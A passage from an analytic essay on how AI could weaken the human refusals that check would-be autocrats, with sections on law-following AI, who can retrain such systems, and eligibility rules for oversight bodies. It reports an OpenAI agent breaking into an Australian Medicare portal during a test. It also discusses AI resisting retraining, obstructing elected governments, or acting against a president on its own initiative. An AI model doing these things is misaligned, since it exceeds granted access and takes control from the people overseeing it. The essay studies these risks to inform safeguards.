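Here q is the chance that enough groups resist together, L is what the ruler loses if they do, and G is what he gains by breaking the limit. If a president would gain 10 by silencing a newspaper and lose 100 if he were removed from office, he will leave the newspaper alone as long as he thinks the chance of effective resistance is above 10%.

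Most of the difficulty lies in q. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) explains that a ruler can usually crush one group that rebels alone. So each group will rebel only if it expects enough of the others to do the same.

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) turned Weingast's model into a laboratory game with a leader and two other players. When the leader robs a player, she loses 6 and he gains only 3, because the theft destroys the rest. The theft fails only if both players challenge it, and a challenge costs each challenger something whether or not it succeeds. Suppose it costs 1 and the leader robs both players. Each should then challenge if she thinks the other is more than one-sixth likely to do the same, so whether they stop him depends on how much they trust each other.

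A clever leader robs only one player and gives the other 1 of the 3 units he has taken. The favoured player would now lose by resisting, so she doesn't resist if she cares only about her own payoff, and the victim gives up.

In the experiment, leaders used this tactic less often when the game was repeated, but still used it at least half the time. They also targeted favoured players who had sided with a victim. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels each round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted him, favoured players became significantly more likely to resist. Letting the two players privately signal their intentions also made the tactic much less common.

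A small game played for money is very different from a coup. But anonymity and private messages both helped in the game, and a government whose AI could read everyone's messages might remove both. That could lower q before robots replaced any soldiers.

### Limits that enough people will defend

A constitution can raise q by specifying when people should act. Leeson and Suarez list three conditions for a constitution to be self-enforcing. Its limits must be clear and public, so that different groups agree on when the ruler has crossed one. The ruler must gain something by obeying it. And it must serve every group whose help a successful revolt would need.

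King John of England agreed to Magna Carta in 1215, but within 90 days he had disregarded it and the country was back in civil war. The 1215 version let 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke it, which gave him little reason to honour it. His son's government reissued the charter without that clause. Leeson and Suarez judge that the reissued charter, which reached its final form in 1225, met all three conditions and restrained the government.

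The third condition puts small groups at a disadvantage. In 1201 John had also confirmed a charter protecting England's Jews, including their freedom to live and travel there, but Edward I expelled them in 1290. Leeson and Suarez argue that the charter did not hold because it failed to serve the other groups whose support it would have needed. Even a durable constitution can have a similar gap. Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except over slavery.

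The theory suggests that a tribune's veto and a court's ruling can serve the same purpose, because the public can learn from either that a president has overstepped a limit. A tribunate that represents nine tenths of the population can also call on many people, but their numbers matter only while they can stop something by acting together. If effective resistance came to depend on the few people who run data centres and robot factories, a ruler would need to keep only those people content. A constitutional promise to everyone else might then be as insecure as the charter of 1201.

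### Concessions under threat

Weingast's groups defend limits that already exist. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why elites ever grant new ones. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, gives a simple version of the model, in which everyone outside the elite gains from a revolution when

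θ > μ

θ (theta) is the share of national income that goes to the rich, and μ (mu) is the share of output that a revolution would destroy for good. Suppose the country produces 100 and the rich receive 40, which leaves 60 for everyone else. A revolution that destroyed 30 would leave them 70 to share, so it would pay. One that destroyed 50 would not.

The rich could promise to share more, but people can organise a revolt only at certain moments, and once the threat has passed, the rich have no reason to keep paying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the Nobel prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year with Simon Johnson, argues more generally that an elite's promise of reform is often not credible because the elite will later want to break it. Giving people the vote is more credible because voters can then set taxes even when there is no threat of revolt.

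In the model, if workers are organised well enough to threaten revolt almost all the time, the rich can buy them off almost all the time and never have to share power. A basic income funded by AI profits might work the same way, but only while its recipients could still pose a threat.

The historical evidence for the theory is fairly good. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) uses revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each European elite felt between 1820 and 1938. It finds strong support for the idea that the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed, especially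 to votes for women.

AI would push the inequality in two directions. It could raise θ by moving income from workers to owners, which gives people more reason to revolt. But Acemoglu's version assumes that every attempted revolution succeeds, and an army of machines could make success very unlikely. To allow for this, let s be the chance of success, and suppose that rebels who lose end up with nothing. A revolt then pays when

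s × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ

If the rich receive 40% of income and a revolution would destroy 30% of output, everyone else can expect to gain from revolting only if the chance of success is at least 86%. If AI raises the share of the rich to 80%, a 29% chance is enough. A government that expected a revolt would therefore need much stronger defences. But if its machines cut the rebels' chance of success to 5%, they could not expect to gain even if the rich took 95% of income.

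Much then depends on whether legal rights last after the threat that won them is gone. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their original model that the elite cannot take the vote back, because people are harder to exclude once they have political parties. That reason holds as long as a government must fear the anger of those parties' members.

### How many people have to refuse

The Roman plebeians won their tribunes by refusing to fight. The separation of powers that Madison defended also depends on refusal, though less visibly. Congress can deny a president money because treasury officials will not pay without its approval. If software made the payments on the president's instruction, a vote in Congress would not stop the spending until someone could make the software stop.

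Officials and soldiers can block an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out, but replacing enough of them with obedient AI could remove this protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order fails if refusals affect at least 20% of the posts needed to carry it out, and that 40% of people would refuse. If AI fills a randomly chosen share a of the posts, the share affected by refusals is 0.4 × (1 − a), which drops below 20% once AI fills more than half of the posts.

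| Posts that obedient AI fills | Posts that refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | The order fails |
| 25% | 30% | The order fails |
| 50% | 20% | The order only just fails |
| 75% | 10% | The order succeeds |
| 90% | 4% | The order succeeds |

Once AI fills more than half the posts, the order goes through, although people are as willing to refuse as they ever were.

The threshold could be much lower than half. A president seeking obedience would first replace the people most likely to refuse. If he could identify them perfectly, he would need to automate only a little over 20% of the posts. People's choices also depend on what they expect others to do, as in Weingast's model. A police officer who would refuse alongside 40% of her colleagues may obey if she expects only 4% to refuse, since she would lose her job without stopping anything.

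In the same model, AI systems can also cause an unlawful order to fail. If AI fills 90% of the posts and a third of the systems refuse unlawful orders, those systems account for 30% of all posts. Human refusals add another 4%, so 34% refuse and the order fails. It would still fail if only about 18% of the systems refused.

### Building AI that refuses

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should be loyal to their employers only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even if its employer ordered it to. Under older proposals, experts would translate statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

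The law restrains human soldiers partly through fear, because a soldier who obeys a criminal order may go to prison. That threat can't deter a robot, so any restraint has to come from how people design it and who controls it afterwards.

Anthropic included a broader rule for its own models in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants the models to have. Because people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to cooperate, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help such people, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account,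 and whether the person is acting openly.

A rule based on legitimacy covers cases that a rule based on law would miss. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company trains a system to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. The system will then follow unethical but legal instructions, which could include building a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI. But "legitimate" is vaguer than "lawful", and here a private company has written the definition.

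A published rule is also weak evidence of how a system will behave under pressure. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make models break such rules. Anthropic says its constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The specialised models that armies and intelligence agencies might use could matter most for preventing coups.

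### Who decides what is lawful

Suppose that on election night a president cites an emergency law and orders the army's robots to seize the ballot boxes from three cities. His lawyers say the law allows it, the opposition says it does not, and no court has ruled. If the robots defer to the president's lawyers, requiring them to follow the law barely constrains him. If they rely on their own reading of the law, a private supplier's software settles a constitutional dispute.

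Robots would be safer if they waited for a judge's approval before carrying out orders that would be hard to undo, and obeyed without waiting when a court could easily reverse the order later. This would require judges on call day and night, and exceptions for real emergencies. A president would probably try to abuse those exceptions by calling everything an emergency.

The law also offers little protection once a leader controls the people who make and interpret it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders the use of AI throughout the executive, with only minimal checks on whether his instructions are legal. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him continue. In March 1933, after arrests and intimidation, the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament's approval. Machines that strictly followed those laws would have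 served Hitler well.

### Who can retrain the system

If an AI system refuses a president's orders, he may be able to have it changed. He could order the supplier to retrain it, or take a copy and have his own engineers remove the refusals. Persuading thousands of soldiers to abandon their principles is much harder.

An AI could in theory resist retraining, but this would be dangerous if its values were wrong. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction or shutdown. Claude may still refuse to take part in something, as a conscientious objector would. These limits are sensible while nobody can reliably check what values a model has learned, but they mean that the protection offered by Claude's refusal depends on the people who control its training.

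A country could require several institutions, such as a court and a tribunate, to each approve any change to the AI that its government uses. Inspectors could then check that the running system matches the approved version by comparing their digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each system's files. This would give the tribunate power without troops, as long as the inspectors could get into the data centres. The arrangement would work equally well if some of the tribunes were rich, though companies would have more reason than before to bribe tribunes.

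### Identical copies

People refuse orders individually and for different reasons, but if copies of the same model fill every post, they will probably all comply or all refuse. Suppose AI fills 90% of the posts, as before, and a given model has an even chance of recognising a certain order as unlawful. If all the AI-filled posts use the same model, the order succeeds half the time.

Buying models from several suppliers makes it more likely that the order will be stopped. If five different models each fill 18% of the posts, a refusal by one model, added to the 4% of posts where humans refuse, is enough to stop it. The chance that all five comply is about 3%. This assumes that the models make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because developers train on much of the same text and one government would write all the contracts.

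The number of suppliers also affects how often lawful orders fail. Suppose each model wrongly refuses one lawful order in twenty, while the remaining people obey. With a single model, 5% of lawful orders fail. With five, an order fails only if at least two models refuse it, which happens about 2% of the time. With four, each model fills 22.5% of the posts, enough to block an order on its own, and about 19% of lawful orders fail. No supplier should therefore run so many posts that its model alone can block a lawful order.

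### When AI obstructs an elected government

Refusals could also let an AI's supplier block an elected government. Suppose voters elect a government that promised to break up the largest AI companies. It orders an agency to collect the companies' records, but the agency's AI, which one of those companies built, refuses on the grounds that the search is unlawful. The company may have trained it to do so, or the refusal may be an honest mistake. Either way, the company now has a veto like the one the tribune Marcus Octavius used against land reform on behalf of landowners in 133 BC, and voters cannot remove the company at the next election.

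Machiavelli's provosts suggest a better design, since they could halt a decision and appeal it but could not block it permanently. An AI system that refused an order could send it to a court at once, with its reasons, and carry it out if the court upheld the order within a few days. A system protects a democracy when it declines to arrest the opposition, but it should have no power to act against the government on its own initiative. If it arrested a president because it had concluded that he was a tyrant, that would be a coup, even if it was right about him.

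An appeal to a court would not help if the judges had joined the power grab. Whoever designs the safeguard has to decide whether corrupt judges or AI errors are the greater risk, and the answer may differ between countries. In a country with honest courts, letting them decide seems clearly better.

### Reasons to think people will keep their leverage

An army that is 90% machines may be a long way off, and a government without clear procedures for acting on AI warnings will not replace its civil service in a year. Bullock and colleagues list reasons why AI that does well on tests takes time to change how people work, including old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff and public distrust. They describe a tax department that tried an AI system for detecting fraud. The system correctly flagged fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the department followed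 up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for such warnings.

Forethought agrees that full automation will take time, but expects competition to push armies towards it. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Building robots that can match soldiers still requires a lot of technical progress. The average pace of automation may also be a poor guide to the risk of a coup, since a few battalions can be enough to carry one out and a president might automate his own guard first.

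Whoever controls the AI will also depend on people for some time. Data centres need electricity, cooling and repair crews. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines from the Netherlands, and an American president cannot order the workers in either place to keep working. This dependence constrains a ruler who wants to stay in power for decades. It would do less to stop him from taking power, because a coup may last only days and the chips he already had would keep working for years.

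A general who helps a president seize power expects a reward. But Forethought points out that a coup leader with enough loyal AI could later replace even his closest allies, so his promises to them are no more credible than those Acemoglu and Robinson's elites make to the poor. Generals, ministers and heads of AI companies therefore have strong selfish reasons to refuse while they still can, and to keep AI of their own that no rival controls. These incentives are a reason for optimism, but they may not be enough. In Cason and Mui's experiment, many favoured players took a small reward and left the victim to resist alone, although they could become the next victim themselves.

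Rivals can restrain one another only if none of them gets far ahead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that AI strong enough for a government to overpower other great powers would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. The race to build it would have to be fast and secret, so the public would have no say. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could keep up if AI improved gradually, and the same should hold for rival companies and parties within a country. The optimistic view that rivals will restrain one another is therefore much more persuasive if progress is gradual.

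A gradual transition would also let a country choose which posts to automate last. In the refusal model, automating posts at random is safe until half are automated, but a country could automate more than that if it kept people in the posts a coup needs most, such as the units around the capital, the offices that count votes and the teams that can shut down a data centre. These people would cost more than machines, and generals would complain that they were slower. The legislature would have to set the list of protected posts in law, because a president who could change it himself would start by replacing the people most likely to refuse his orders.

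## Whom a class-specific rule would have to exclude in an AI economy

McCormick's rule closes the tribunate to the richest tenth of households. It would probably admit the commander of an automated garrison near the capital if he lived on a salary and owned little besides a house, but it would exclude a wealthy retired dentist who commands nobody. Supporters of class-specific institutions use wealth as the test because money has long been the main way for a private person to gain power over others. If control of AI becomes another way, a wealth test may exclude the wrong people.

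### Five people and four tests

Consider five invented Americans:

- A retired dentist has a house and savings that put her just inside the top tenth by wealth.
- A billionaire made his money in property and has no stake in any AI company.
- A general on a military salary commands automated forces.
- The head of an AI company controls a leading model through shares that carry extra votes.
- A mid-level engineer at that company is able to alter the model, though she has no authority to decide how it should behave.

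The general, the company head and the engineer could each do serious harm with AI. The table applies simple versions of four possible tests: whether a person is in the richest tenth, holds public office (including military command), has authority over a powerful AI system, or has a university degree.

| Person | Wealth | Public office | Control of AI | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
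| Billionaire | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded if he has a degree |
| General | Admitted, unless his pension counts | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Company head | Almost certainly excluded | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded if he has a degree |
| Engineer | Depends on her shares | Admitted | Admitted, unless access counts as control | Almost certainly excluded |

The wealth test usually excludes the company head, but only because people who control large companies tend to be rich. Someone who owned 2% of a company's shares would have just over half the votes if each of those shares carried 50 votes and every other share carried one. The head of a charity that owned an AI company could control the company without owning any shares.

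The wealth cutoff also changes over time. The top tenth of American households began at $1.94 million in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, according to the finance site Harness. Yi Liu, who runs a website on household wealth, calculates from the 2025 survey that it now begins at about $2.54 million. If both figures are right, a dentist whose wealth stayed at $2.2 million would have been excluded from the tribunate in 2022 but eligible in 2025.

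If the rule excludes anyone who holds public office, it excludes a general but not a billionaire or the head of an AI company, although both may have more influence than most officials. If it excludes anyone who controls AI, it excludes the general and the company head. It does not exclude the billionaire, but he could soon buy an AI company, which would bring him under the rule.

Education is the weakest of the four tests. Graduates fill most legislatures, which is some reason to want a body without them. But the test would exclude over a third of American adults, including most nurses and teachers, while admitting several famous technology founders who dropped out of university. It would also remove the people best able to explain to the other members how an AI model works.

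### Winters's case for a wealth line

Jeffrey Winters, the political scientist who reviewed McCormick's book, gives a good reason to keep wealth as the test. In the FORO interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), he distinguishes oligarchs from other elites by the source of their power. Many elites depend on other people's support, as a senator depends on voters. Others, such as dictators and warlords, have power that nobody chose to give them. Oligarchs get their power from great wealth, which they can put to endless political uses without answering to anyone.

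Winters thinks all oligarchs want to protect their fortunes from redistribution, even when they disagree about everything else. They pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to do it, and he cites estimates that $30–40 trillion sits in secretive offshore havens. On this theory, a class-specific rule would have to exclude the property billionaire as well as the company head, because both have reason to fight a tax on capital. Saint-Paul's model gives reason for some caution, since a few of its oligarchs want a redistributive tax that would bring them more customers.

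However, Winters's theory does not support drawing the line at the top tenth. He says that owning a house, a car or a small restaurant gives nobody great power. CBS News reported in early 2026 that Elon Musk was worth $668 billion, which is over 250,000 times the wealth a household needs to enter the top tenth. Arlen and Rossi, who proposed linked tribunates, also warn in *Must Realists Be Pessimists About Democracy?* (2020) against conflating the "mass affluent" with oligarchs, who have tens of millions of dollars or more. They cite a survey of wealthy Americans in which people with at least $40 million held more extreme views on regulation and welfare than people with $5 million or less. Yet they keep McCormick's way of choosing members.

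Grouping dentists with billionaires might even benefit the billionaires. Winters, quoted in a Prospect review of a later book of his, says the present system keeps "the masses focused on each other rather than looking upward".

The company head is harder to classify. La Vie des idées (2012), in a review of Winters's earlier book *Oligarchy*, quotes his definition of oligarchs as people who "command and control massive concentrations of material resources" that they can use to defend their wealth or position. Those resources could include data centres that the company head runs but pension funds mostly own. A law based on this definition would have to count what people command as well as what they own.

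The theory is least useful for the general. Voters and governments can normally take power back from an elite who abuses it, but dismissing the general might achieve nothing if his machines still obeyed him. Winters does describe "warring" oligarchs, such as chiefs in ancient Denmark, who defended their property with their own weapons. The reviewer objects that his examples do not show that these men fought mainly to protect wealth, because they may have gathered wealth to protect their power and lives. If the reviewer is right, a general with no fortune to defend could be just as dangerous.

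### Is a rough line good enough?

Supporters of a wealth cutoff can accept that it misclassifies some people. Harting claims only that members without wealth are more likely to act for ordinary citizens, because they suffer from oligarchy themselves. He grants that some of them will not.

This defence becomes stronger if AI moves income from workers to owners. In the third quarter of 2025, the top tenth held 68% of American household wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures on the website Wealth in America. If returns on capital were divided the same way, this group would receive most of the extra income. The dentist's retirement fund would grow with AI profits, and she might vote against taxing them, so excluding her would be less of a mistake than it first appears.

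A higher line would spare her, but it would also admit other wealthy people whose combined holdings are large. In those figures, the richest 1% held 31.7% of household wealth and the next 9% held 36.4%. FRED Blog's *Trends in the US distribution of net worth* shows that the group between the 90th and 99th percentiles has had the largest share for most of the time since 1989. A line at $40 million would exclude people who can influence politics on their own, but it would admit millions of others who share their interest in high returns on capital. Legislators would have to decide whether they feared individual power or a common interest, because no single line addresses both well.

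A percentile threshold is also an odd choice if the institution is meant to be temporary, as Harting wants, because somebody will be in the top tenth however equal a country becomes. A threshold of 200 times the median household's wealth, or about $43 million on Liu's figures, would exclude fewer people as the largest fortunes shrank, and eventually nobody. McCormick would let the tribunes propose a stricter threshold, subject to a referendum, but Harting would want the excluded group to shrink over time.

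Even a perfectly placed wealth line would not deal with the general, whose power does not depend on his income from capital.

### Choosing members from everyone

Prinz and Westphal (2024), in *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation*, support a tribunate but reject fixed tests of income, wealth or education. They think such tests oversimplify the difference between elites and ordinary people. Power can be political, social or cultural as well as economic, and it is not yet fully clear how these forms work together. Defining the elite by wealth in a constitution also fixes in advance which conflict the tribunate is meant to address, leaving less room for new conflicts that do not follow class lines.

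Prinz and Westphal would therefore choose the assembly's members by lot from everyone who lives in the country. The assembly would sit alongside the existing institutions. Besides contesting concentrated power, it is meant to identify new lines of conflict, put neglected subjects on the agenda and try out political experiments.

AI could easily create a conflict that doesn't divide people by wealth. If one company's software began running dental practices and dictating their prices, dentists might side with their receptionists against it. A tribunate that barred the richest tenth would hear from the receptionists but leave out many of the dentists.

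Another argument for an open lottery is that it would rarely select anyone with power over AI. The United States has about 270 million adults, so each would have roughly a one in five million chance a year of joining a body of 51. If 10,000 of them had authority over a powerful AI system or could secretly alter one, the chance of drawing even one of these people would be about one in 500. McCormick's line would exclude around 27 million adults, but the general would still be eligible.

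Arlen and Rossi would reply that exclusion also gives ordinary citizens a shared identity, which matters because many people vote with their group. An open lottery loses most of this benefit. But a shared identity helps only if it unites people against those who dominate them, and a rule that separates a dentist from her receptionist may not do that.

In *Democratic Innovation Beyond Contestation*, Austrup (2024) proposes changing who sits in ordinary legislatures, where the affluent are heavily overrepresented. He supports reserving a quarter of the seats, as in Hamilton's proposal, and setting quotas for working-class candidates on party lists. A quota specifies whom to include, so it may offend fewer people than an exclusion rule. But it would be harder to apply once AI had replaced many workers, because officials would have to decide whether a lorry driver who last drove ten years ago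 was still working class.

### Excluding people by what they control

A lottery cannot fill every important post. Voters elect legislators, and governments appoint regulators. For these posts, a rule could apply to people because of a function they perform, and only while they perform it.

Arlen and Rossi's proposal is a partial solution. Each of their five assemblies would oversee one way in which the rich gain influence: holding office, lobbying directly, funding groups such as super PACs, owning media, and giving to charity. The first assembly could start one impeachment a year. Each of the others could veto one measure and call one referendum a year in its own field. But all five would oversee influence that comes from wealth. The company head could quietly tell his model to favour one party's candidates without spending anything, and it is unclear which assembly could act.

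Existing laws come closer to a rule based on function:

- **Conflicts of interest.** American law forbids most executive officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. An official with shares in an AI company can sell them, stay out of the decision or seek a waiver. The rule does not cover the president or members of Congress.
- **Bankers.** Each regional Federal Reserve bank has nine directors, and banks choose three of them to represent the banks. The other six may not work for a bank or sit on its board, and three of those six may not own bank shares either.
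- **Military officers.** A recently retired officer cannot become secretary of defence unless Congress passes an exception. Congress has done so for three men, in 1950, 2017 and 2021.

A similar rule for AI might cover anyone with authority over what a leading system is trained to do, who may use it, or what large numbers of its copies do. They could not sit in the legislature, run a ministry or join a body that oversees AI. The rule would exclude a company head or general with this authority, but not a dentist or billionaire without it.

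The engineer needs different treatment because she has access to the model but no authority over it. Requiring a colleague to approve every change she makes would be more useful than barring her from parliament, which would not stop her from tampering with the model at work.

### Equal citizenship and the limits of a function rule

A function rule is much easier to reconcile with equal citizenship. It treats rich and modestly paid company heads alike, and either can regain eligibility by giving up control. The dentist could also regain eligibility under a wealth line by giving away her savings, but she would lose her security in old age. Restrictions on bankers and generals do not usually suggest that they are lesser citizens.

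The rule would still limit voters' choices, since they might want the company head as their senator. A milder version would let him run and make him give up his voting shares only if he won. The American Constitution already has a similar rule for executive officials, who can run for Congress but cannot keep their old job once they take their seat.

A government could also abuse the definition, for example if a president set the threshold for a "leading" system to cover a critic's company but not a supporter's. Even a definition written in good faith can fail when a company's status changes. Stephen Friedman chaired the board of the New York Federal Reserve in 2008 while he was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. When Goldman became a bank holding company that September, his position conflicted with the rules. The New York Fed asked for a waiver, he bought more Goldman shares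 before it was granted, and he resigned in 2009 after newspapers reported the purchases. An AI rule would need a deadline for giving up control and a public record of every waiver. It would also have to count votes that relatives or trusts held for the company head, so that he couldn't keep control by transferring his shares to them.

The function rule would achieve only part of what McCormick and Harting want from exclusion. It would stop one person from combining private control of AI with public authority over it, but it would not keep rich members from dominating a discussion or make citizens more wary of wealth. Austrup points out that elites also shape policy from outside the legislature, for example through the media they own. The company head may never want public office, so duties would restrain him more than a bar on holding it, especially a duty to serve lawful customers on equal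 terms or to let inspectors examine the model.

A class-specific rule cannot bar a president from controlling the government's AI, because that control comes with the office. It could require a company head to give up the company before becoming president and keep the president's subordinates off the bodies that inspect his AI systems. A general would also be ineligible for those bodies, but he would still command his machines unless the law required someone else to approve his orders.

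## Whether public institutions learn enough and act soon enough

Inspectors can do little if they don't understand a system, or if its developer has replaced it by the time they arrive. Class-specific and class-neutral bodies face both problems, because developers know far more about their systems than anyone who oversees them, and AI changes faster than law.

A developer holds a model's training data, its test results and the records of what early versions did, while a regulator mostly knows what the developer chooses to tell it. Handing over the records would not close this gap, because there are so many of them. In October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for cases in which its AI agents had misbehaved, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A year at that rate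 would cost about $183 million, which few regulators could afford.

### What the rules could compel in late 2026

By then the European Union and several American states had passed laws aimed at companies that train the most capable models. Six technology companies had also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (chapter on general-purpose models) | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with stricter duties normally starting at 10^25 training operations | Documents, access for tests, fixes, and withdrawal of a model |
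| California | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety plans, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, also defined by computing power and revenue | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours |
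| Illinois | Frontier developers | Audits, from about 18 months after signature |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nothing, though the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

These rules apply to companies based on what they do, regardless of how rich their owners are. They differ most in their maximum fines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3% would be almost $1 billion.

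Nearly all the duties concern safety. California's law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A company that cut off a newspaper would fall far short of this threshold, as would one that slowly made every ministry dependent on it. The EU's code of practice for developers names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last might cover a model that secretly favoured one party's candidates. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a general with an automated garrison.

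Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that the AI Act classifies systems by how people use them, so officials scrutinize a product most closely after its developer has decided what it can do. They think this leaves the concentration of power among developers underexamined. The criticism fits most of the Act better than it fits the chapter on general-purpose models, which regulates the models themselves. Even that chapter deals mainly with what a model might do, and hardly at all with how many people depend on the company behind it.

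Some of these powers could still help by accident. An EU official authorized to test whether a model can design weapons could also notice signs of a hidden loyalty, if the law gave her a reason to look.

### How far AI could move in eighteen months

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used a stricter version of the measure, both estimated in 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months.

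Illinois's audits start about 18 months after signature, which leaves time for 4.5 doublings:

2^4.5 ≈ 23

If the best model could complete a 16-hour task on the day the governor signed, its successors could complete a task of about nine working weeks by the time the auditors started. This result is very sensitive to the doubling time. With METR's estimate of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, task length would grow by a factor of 6. With its estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024, task length would grow by a factor of about 70.

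The measure has serious limits. It relies mostly on software tasks with clear goals, and an army would not trust a model that fails half the time. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its set of tasks has too few long ones. A model that can handle tasks 23 times as long is also not 23 times as dangerous. The arithmetic better supports a modest claim, that a test written when a law passes may be badly out of date when officials first use it.

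Legislators can reduce the problem by avoiding rules that depend on what models can do. A duty to report incidents within three days goes out of date more slowly than a threshold of 10^26 operations, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government institute, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

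In November, at a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how slowly the news travelled. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except the last, which is the date of the prime minister's announcement.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
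| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out | 92 |
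| 24 September | The prime minister told the public | 97 |

Early accounts, such as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in America when it happened. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days, but this mixes dates from two time zones.

OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days. For at least the next 29 days, it knew but told nobody in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have eliminated most of that 29-day delay, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days. California's deadline might not have applied even if the portal had been Californian, because the state's law mainly covers incidents that injure people or point to a catastrophic risk.

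The government did little better than OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach. His office heard nine days after Services Australia had received the email. The agency had marked the incident as low impact and had not contacted the AI Safety Institute, the one public body set up to understand such incidents. A minister's adviser suggested briefing the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

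The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. There can be good reasons to keep a security flaw quiet, but by then the portal had been offline for three days. When a breach embarrasses both a company and a government, both have an interest in delaying disclosure, and notifying only the government does not protect the public from that delay.

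Twelve days after the announcement, a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in Sydney. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An Australian committee has little power over someone in California. But Kwon apologised, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and said the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. He also supported a legal duty to disclose such incidents.

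KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, a large improvement on 83 days. This was the week before the hearing, so bad publicity probably did more than the committee to bring about the improvement, and OpenAI could return to slower reporting at any time. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, about two doublings after the breach.

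### The Defense Department and Anthropic

American courts moved much faster in a dispute over military AI, although they left its central question open.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using special versions of Claude in March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

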